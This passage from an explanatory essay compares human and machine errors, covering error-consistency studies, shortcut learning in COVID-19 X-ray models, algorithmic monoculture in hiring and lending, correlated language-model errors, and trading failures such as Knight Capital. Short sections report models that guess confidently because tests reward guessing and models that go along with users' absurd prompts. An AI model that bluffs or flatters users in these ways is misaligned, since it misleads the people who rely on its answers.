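Two accurate observers agree most of the time even if they work in completely different ways, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore discount the agreement that chance alone would produce. They call the result error consistency and measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

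Two observers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases, and a kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts. A negative kappa means that their errors overlap less than chance predicts.

Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge the same 1,000 applications and each gets 900 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 81 per cent of applications and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and they share 50 errors instead of the 10 expected by chance.

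A second opinion is more useful as a check when the officer and the model make different mistakes. If the officer decides each case without seeing the model's score, the two will disagree on 90 of the model's 100 errors when kappa is 0, but on only 50 when it is 0.44. However, the bank will also have more disagreements to settle when kappa is 0, 180 instead of 100.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. Kappa is harder to interpret when their accuracies differ. For example, a person who is right 90 per cent of the time and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time must disagree on at least 30 per cent of cases, so their kappa cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the model fails on every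 case that the person gets wrong. If one observer never errs, kappa is 0 whatever the other's accuracy.

### Pictures that people and networks misread

In the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. In one set of 1,280 pictures, objects had the shape of one thing and the surface texture of another. For these pictures, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the errors more like people's. The networks' errors overlapped heavily with each other's.

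A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, and tested 52 models on the same pictures. Four of the models show that accuracy is only loosely related to making human-like errors.

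| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was far more accurate than people, but its errors resembled human errors about as little as AlexNet's did. The more accurate models made errors more like people's on five kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12.

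Some of the gap comes from the measure, because a model much better or worse than people cannot reach a high kappa with them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which compared networks with monkey brains, found a kappa of 0.13 between networks and monkeys and only 0.22 between monkeys. It attributes the low human figures at least partly to unequal accuracy. The measure is also noisy. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with margins of error, they could not reliably separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking, but people still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people.

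In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reused the same human data and grouped the pictures by how much each distortion had reduced people's accuracy, to compare models on pictures that people found about equally hard. Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, made errors most like people's overall, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

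They also counted how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to people on this measure. A blurred picture that makes a person see a particular wrong object may therefore lead a network to the same wrong answer, although the network fails on many pictures that people get right. CLIP and the other models in this analysis are several years older than the chat models that now read pictures.

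### The same kind of mistake on different puzzles

For language models, the best recent evidence comes from ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the wrong answers of more than 1,700 people with those of two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. People solved 59.9 per cent of the puzzles on one attempt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B solved between 25.0 and 72.3 per cent, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. These two models do not represent the most capable ones, which now solve nearly all of the puzzles.

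To find out what rule a solver might have used, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed edits to it, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong answer as the person or model. They found such programs for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the machine errors. The programs show rules that would produce those answers, but they don't show the thinking that led to the rules.

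In both groups, the recovered rules were usually simpler than the correct ones, and the most common fault was using the wrong feature of the picture. GPT-OSS-120B's rules were even simpler when it did less reasoning. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using the programs behind them. The classifiers did not do reliably better than chance for the two model settings that were more accurate than people.

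But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. A bank could likewise find the kinds of mistakes its model makes familiar and still be surprised by which applicants they affect.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that even when models failed on the same memory trials as people, they often made a different type of mistake. In one task, the models had to repeat a string of digits. When prompted in a way that made their scores more like people's, the models gave the right number of digits in 87 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 55 per cent for people. They typically repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people seldom do.

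### A diagnosis from the edge of the X-ray

Shortcut learning explains some errors that a person would not make. It occurs when a model relies on a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not when the model is used. The best-known medical example is a 2021 study of COVID-19 detection by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one collection and those of uninfected people from another. A network could then use any difference between the collections, such as how a hospital labelled its X-rays, to separate the two groups as accurately as it could by using signs of disease in the lungs.

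DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind. As in the studies of sentencing scores, they measured the chance that a network would score an infected patient's scan higher than an uninfected person's. That chance was close to 1 on new scans from the same collections, but fell to about 0.7 to 0.8 on scans from other hospitals.

The researchers looked for the cause in three ways. They mapped which pixels most influenced the output, and the maps highlighted the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, as well as the lungs. They trained another kind of network to make scans of uninfected people look infected, and it altered the markings as well as the lungs. Finally, they edited scans, for instance by copying the letters from an infected patient's scan onto an uninfected person's, and the predicted risk rose. The last test is the most convincing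 because it changed one thing and measured the effect, whereas a map of influential pixels can mislead.

No radiologist would diagnose an infection from the letter "R". The study also casts doubt on one of London's safeguards, testing a model on several varied data sets. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut can go undetected in a test at a new hospital if its scans contain the same irrelevant clue.

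Shortcuts seem to come more from the training data than from a network's design. Geirhos and colleagues trained one copy of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs repainted in the style of artworks. On outline drawings, agreement between the two copies' errors had a kappa of only 0.10, compared with 0.68 between the copy trained on ordinary photographs and a network of another design trained on those photographs. The gap nearly vanished on silhouettes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

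People take shortcuts too. In one ARC puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues estimate that about 21 per cent of the human errors they could reconstruct came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. Another person can at least see the clue these people chose and argue about it, whereas a network can use a clue that a doctor has learned to ignore.

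### Are language models' errors scattered?

Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that language models' mistakes come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around topics. Newer results suggest otherwise. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) compared people with models that handle both text and pictures on a task of finding objects that did not fit a scene spatially. People's accuracy stayed within a few percentage points from one type of object to another, while the models' accuracy varied widely, which means their errors were concentrated in certain types.

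Different language models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 openly available models on everyday reasoning and found that even odd failures on particular questions recurred across models, which would be unlikely if errors were random. A supervisor could learn where a model tends to fail, but only by testing it, since experience with human colleagues would be a poor guide.

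### Do the errors track difficulty?

Schneier and Sanders also suggested that a model might fail on easy questions as readily as on hard ones. Lexin Zhou and colleagues had tested a similar idea in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They gave tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions to successive versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM language models, and compared the results with how hard people found each task.

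Models failed more often on tasks that people found harder, but Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely on the answers. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on hard tasks and still made mistakes on easy ones. A person who can solve a difficult equation can almost always add two small numbers, and an examiner who assumes the same of a model will skip easy questions that need checking.

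The models in that study are now old, but the ARC results still show only a weak link between how hard a puzzle is for people and how hard it is for a model. A correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 means people's difficulty ranking accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a model's ranking. If lending resembles these puzzles, a bank that reviews only the files people find hardest will miss many of the model's errors. To find out how many, it would also need to check a sample of easy files.

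### Do models sound equally sure when they are wrong?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record. For example, of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be right. If the bank's model gives its score as a probability, the same test applies, and about 794 of every 1,000 applicants who score 0.794 should default.

Schneier and Sanders have better support on this point. Zhou and colleagues found that early language models often avoided a question, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give no marks for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

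If that is right, developers can change it. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, but 46 per cent of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 24 per cent for the older model. More than half of its answers were still wrong, though the questions were chosen to be hard, and the figures come from the company that sells the models.

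Some models also agree with a user's mistake. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that two older chat models that read pictures agreed with absurd prompts 75 and 78 per cent of the time. Two models that only match pictures with captions did so 12 and 8 per cent of the time, which again suggests that the fault depends on how developers build and train a model.

A model's internal confidence may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the wording of its explanation. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people who read language models' explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the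 answers more accurately. People's confidence in themselves is not a reliable guide either, as with the participants who confidently defended a photograph they had not chosen.

### Mistakes that people and machines share

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they reproduce some human errors. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that both people and models judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but the flaw is easy to miss because the conclusion is true.

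*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found similar agreement between people and models on particular questions, and changing a single word could alter the accuracy of both. The paper also considers whether language models wrote some of the answers attributed to people, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Such answers are a growing problem for every study that recruits people online.

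Even alterations like those in the pictures Zittrain cites, such as the cat that Google's classifier labelled guacamole, can influence human vision. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several image networks and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations pushed people's answers towards the same wrong category. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people as long as they wanted and asked, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to look like a cat to a network more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat. The effect on people was small, but it suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns.

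### Which mistakes a checker would notice

How easily a checker catches an unfamiliar mistake depends on what the checker can see. Anyone who reads in a report that cabbages eat goats will notice the error, probably sooner than they would notice a plausible wrong figure typed by a tired colleague. The strange error is easier to catch here because it appears in the text and the reader already knows the truth.

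A model can make a strange mistake in its calculation and still produce an ordinary-looking number. A credit score of 0.794 looks the same whether the model got it from missed payments or from a date typed in the wrong order, and a COVID-19 score looks the same whether it is based on the lungs or on the letters at the edge of the scan. A doctor who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with, but one who reads the scan first may notice the error if the score disagrees with their own reading.

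Old safeguards that check for human slips can also miss machine errors. Suppose a bank checks copied account numbers by counting the digits. If errors followed the pattern in the memory tests, the count would catch 45 per cent of people's wrong numbers but only 13 per cent of the models'. A check digit, which the bank calculates from the other digits, would catch any single wrong digit, whether a person or a model made the mistake.

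## Whether errors cancel out or pile up in markets and lending

If a loan officer wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can try another officer at another bank. But if both banks use the same model, both may make the same mistake. Comparing people and machines by accuracy alone misses this, because two lenders' average accuracy is the same whether their errors affect the same people or different ones.

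### Five hundred errors, arranged differently

Suppose a bank makes N decisions, each with probability p of being wrong. It should expect Np errors, however the errors are related. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that expectation, does depend on how they are related. Each decision adds p(1 − p) to it. Each decision also forms a pair with the N − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between two decisions' errors. If r is 0 the errors are independent, and if r is 1 the decisions are all right or all wrong together. Adding everything up gives

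variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The table gives results for 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 5 per cent. Its last column is N divided by the term in square brackets, which is the number of independent decisions that would have the same relative spread.

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent decisions |
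|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 219 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 690 | 10 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,179 | 1 |

If a bank makes 10,000 decisions a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between about 450 and 550. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, a year with more than 1,000 errors would not be unusual. If the correlation is 1, the bank has a 95 per cent chance of making no errors and a 5 per cent chance of getting all 10,000 decisions wrong.

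An example can give "human errors scaled up" a precise meaning. Suppose 100 loan officers decide 100 files each. Every officer has quirks, so errors within one officer's files have a correlation of 0.1, but different officers err independently. The standard deviation of the total number of errors is about 72. If one model with the same error rate decides all 10,000 files, and its errors also have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 690. But officers who share their training and prejudices do not err independently. A correlation of only 0.01 between different officers' errors would raise the officers' standard deviation from 72 to about 228.

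Shared errors can therefore be worse than independent ones at the same average accuracy. If each wrong decision does the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm is the same in every row of the table. The spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a bank with enough capital to survive 1,000 bad loans is safe if its errors are independent but at considerable risk if they are correlated.

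### How much people disagree

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same cases. A typical pair of underwriters set premiums that differed by 55 per cent of their average, as when one sets $9,500 and the other $16,700. Most executives had expected about 10 per cent.

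The book also reanalyses a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and the standard deviation between judges was 3.4 years. Part of this variation was level noise, meaning that some judges are harsher than others overall. The rest was pattern noise, meaning that a judge is unusually harsh or lenient towards particular kinds of case. Each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and their squares add up to the square of the total.

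A single model that gives the same output for the same file would remove both kinds of variation, but its own quirks would affect defendants in every court that used it. Replacing the judges with the model could therefore make the average sentence more accurate and the total error less predictable.

Kahneman and colleagues warn against assuming that errors are harmless because they average out. If an insurer charges one customer too much and another too little, it loses the first customer's contract and loses money on the second customer's claim, even if its average premium is right.

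People also share biases, which do not average out. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, note that hiring managers with the same prejudices will reject the same people. But they also cite evidence that 21 per cent of firms are responsible for 46 per cent of the racial bias in decisions about interviews, so an applicant who meets prejudice at one firm may still be treated fairly at the next.

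### Two firms, one ranking

In an algorithmic monoculture, many institutions that would otherwise decide separately use the same or similar models. The usual objection to this comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

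In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but the two evaluators make their errors independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

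If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the second name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the top two candidates on one ranking, and σ₁ the value of the top candidate on another ranking that is independent and equally accurate. For the firm that hires second, the gain from having an independent ranking is

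the average of (π₁ − π₂), counted only in cases where π₁ ≠ σ₁

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that a fresh opinion on the candidates is worth having, and that a firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Under these two conditions, they prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither had it. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows every driver down.

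Monoculture, in which firms share one algorithm, causes only small losses in these examples. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare can be about 4 per cent lower than with human evaluators. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. When the algorithm is much more accurate than people, everyone gains from it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, monoculture has no effect. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking.

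*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, however many firms and rankings there are, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each pursues its own interest. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms hire earlier anyway, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, at least half comes from people who are still available, and firms could get equally good ones by switching rankings. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well. The proof requires that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second condition without limit, the loss has no limit either. Even when both conditions hold, the bound allows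 a loss of up to half the best possible value, which is weak reassurance for the people affected.

The mathematics describes firms that can each hire only one person. A bank can lend to thousands, and a rival's loan does not usually stop it from lending, so the result applies to lending only where lenders compete for a few good borrowers. The mathematics also covers only the firms' gains, not what happens to the people they reject.

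### Refused by everyone

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. To separate this from ordinary inaccuracy, they compare its frequency with what independent errors would produce:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

If three lenders each misjudge 10 per cent of applicants, and their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of applicants will be misjudged by all three. If the actual figure is 2 per cent, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected from independent errors, is 20. No lender could discover this from its own records, and requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals would not reveal it either.

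The researchers tested whether shared training data could be a cause, partly using records of 1,000 German credit contracts. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it was large. When both models learned from records of the same people, they were generally wrong about the same people more often than when they learned from records of different people, although their accuracy was almost the same. Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on one had fewer errors in common than classifiers trained from scratch.

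Commercial systems share many more errors than they would by chance. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 collections of text, speech and images. Given the error rates of three services on one set of spoken digits, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of recordings if their errors were independent, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. Later versions did little to help the people whom every service had failed. When Amazon improved its classifier of customer reviews between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 reviews that all three services had misread, but introduced 78 new failures of the same kind.

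Some of this could be explained by cases that are hard for every system. Toups and colleagues calculate that independent systems would produce roughly the same pattern if a quarter of the cases were about three and a half times as hard as the average. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than two models' did, relative to what independence would predict. Unlike the doctors' shared failures, the models' were concentrated on dark skin.

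The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used models from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a separate model for each position usually compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. Some models served several employers. On average, the models advised against 41.8 per cent of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received a negative recommendation for all ten. If the average rate applied to every position and the decisions were independent, about one in 6,000 would have.

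The researchers then ran the stored game results through every model. Each applicant would have passed at least one. But an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is the best evidence that monoculture changes who is shut out, but it is imperfect. The economists had invented their applicants and assigned many of their characteristics at random, so few would have been much stronger or weaker than the rest. The pymetrics records also don't show which rejections were mistakes.

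*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophy paper that also focuses on hiring, questions whether monoculture raises the risk of exclusion and argues that the other objections are not decisive against monoculture in general. The pymetrics figures are evidence that monoculture does raise that risk, at least for people who apply to a limited number of jobs.

### Different models, same wrong answer

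Lenders could avoid depending on one model by buying from different companies, but this helps only if the companies' models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. In another comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

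Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An institution that buys the most accurate model available may therefore make the same mistakes as its competitors.

Kim and colleagues simulated the consequences with real résumés. If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3 per cent of applicants get no interview. When each firm instead ranked the applicants with a language model chosen at random from 20, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may not have deserved one. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get the ones they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among many offers. The firms did best when they used the latest model from each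 AI company, even though those models were correlated.

Newer studies also find shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting did not always select it.

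Forecasts allow a rough comparison between models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier work that put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. Part of the difference may be due to the people not answering the same questions as the models.

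Averaging repeated answers from one model removes less error than averaging answers from several models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging any number of models reduces error no more than averaging 1.7 independent estimates would. An audit of the answer key found too few mistakes to explain the result.

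The correlation between pairs can still understate the danger. For example, three lenders might face four equally common types of applicant. Each lender wrongly refuses one type that the other two accept, and all three refuse the fourth. Each lender then refuses half the applicants, and any two both refuse a quarter, as they would if they decided independently. The correlation between every pair is zero, but 25 per cent of applicants are refused by all three, twice the 12.5 per cent expected if all three decided independently.

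*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures it on 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change it noticeably. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company.

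### Traders that react alike

In a market, correlated errors can also reinforce each other, because one trader's sale lowers the price the next trader sees. People are prone to this, as in an information cascade, where traders ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them, so one early mistake can spread through the whole group.

Language models may be less prone to herding than finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to professionals. The models followed their own evidence 61 to 97 per cent of the time, while the professionals did so 46 to 51 per cent of the time. Cascades affected at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions, compared with about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

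But traders can act together without copying anyone, if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. If M traders' errors each have variance v and correlation r, the variance of their average error is v[r + (1 − r)/M]. Adding traders shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't reduce rv, which comes from the errors they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that this kind of shared error remains in simulated markets of language-model traders, and argues that feedback lets it compound over time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula in the table, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.7. The paper also feeds language models' decisions into a simulated market to find how many similar traders it takes to cause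 a crash. The accuracy of that result depends on how well the simulation represents real markets, where people and other programs also trade.

### Five months to explain half an hour

The most famous crash involving automated trading took place on 6 May 2010. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of US shares was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. It recovered most of the sudden fall within minutes. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their full account on 30 September, almost five months later.

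Investigators traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. At 2.32 in the afternoon, it began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

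At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Many firms' programs had meanwhile withdrawn from the share market, leaving sellers with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

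A feedback loop between simple rules caused the damage, as with the two booksellers on Amazon, but this crash, unlike the booksellers' prices, still has no agreed explanation. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the fund's order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in the contract and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. Nanex, a market data company, also disputed the regulators' account of the fund's role. In 2015 the US government charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this kind of manipulation. In 2017 the researchers Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that market conditions and the fund's order were enough to cause the crash without him.

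### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 had a simpler explanation. The next day Knight blamed a software installation, but the SEC did not set out the explanation until its order of October 2013.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that signalled to the function when it had filled a customer's order, without retesting the function. In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

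When trading opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The errors on that server were almost perfectly correlated, because every order with the switch on went wrong for the same reason.

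Edge blames a bug in the new program, but the SEC's account gives human error a larger role. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. When the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. No rival explanation has gained much support.

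Both events show that software can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening, and that a readable program does not guarantee a quick or agreed explanation when it interacts with others. The five-second pause also shows that a simple brake can help without a diagnosis. Because the programs followed rules that people had written, the events cannot show whether learned models would make more correlated errors, or whether investigators could find the cause inside one. Investigators at Knight could point to an old function and a missing file, but a trading model with billions of parameters may have no such part to find.

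### Shared suppliers in finance

Financial authorities have better evidence that firms depend on the same AI suppliers than that this dependence causes harm. In a survey of 118 firms that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of all those named, and the top three cloud suppliers for 73 per cent. Almost half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, but the AI made decisions without any human involvement in only 2 per cent of uses.

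Drawing on this survey, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risks, and that traders with similar models could sell together in a crisis. These were projections, and the committee did not attribute any past crisis to shared AI models. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, reported that authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring AI and lacked good data on firms' dependence on particular suppliers. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which models what might happen if millions of investors took advice from a few similar systems, lists the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among the other bodies that regard concentration and correlation as risks to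 stability.

Lenders can all misjudge the same risk without AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the law professors Citron and Pasquale, who judged that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed before the last financial crisis. Those methods relied on people and conventional software.

Failures at shared suppliers have already done harm. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services at several banks, including Lloyds in Britain, and customers lost access for hours. The fault was in conventional software that managed internet addresses, not in a decision-making model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for waiting to see what AI would do to the financial system, and urged the Bank of England and the Financial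 Conduct Authority to test how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

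## Whether developers can explain an error after it happens

Investigators looked for a faulty function at Knight Capital, but they cannot do that with a fitted model. Suppose the bank gives an investigator everything it holds on the applicant who scored 0.794, including the model, its parameters and its training data, and lets her change anything and rerun the model. If she still cannot explain the refusal, the obstacle is the model's complexity or the weakness of her tools, not secrecy.

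Her evidence could vary greatly in strength. She might report that applicants with low incomes tend to get high scores, which is only a correlation. She might repeat an untested explanation that fits the facts. Or she might change only the thing she suspects, keep everything else the same, and find that the score falls. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they edited the COVID-19 scans.

### Sharing out the credit for a score

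Many feature attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with n inputs, input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

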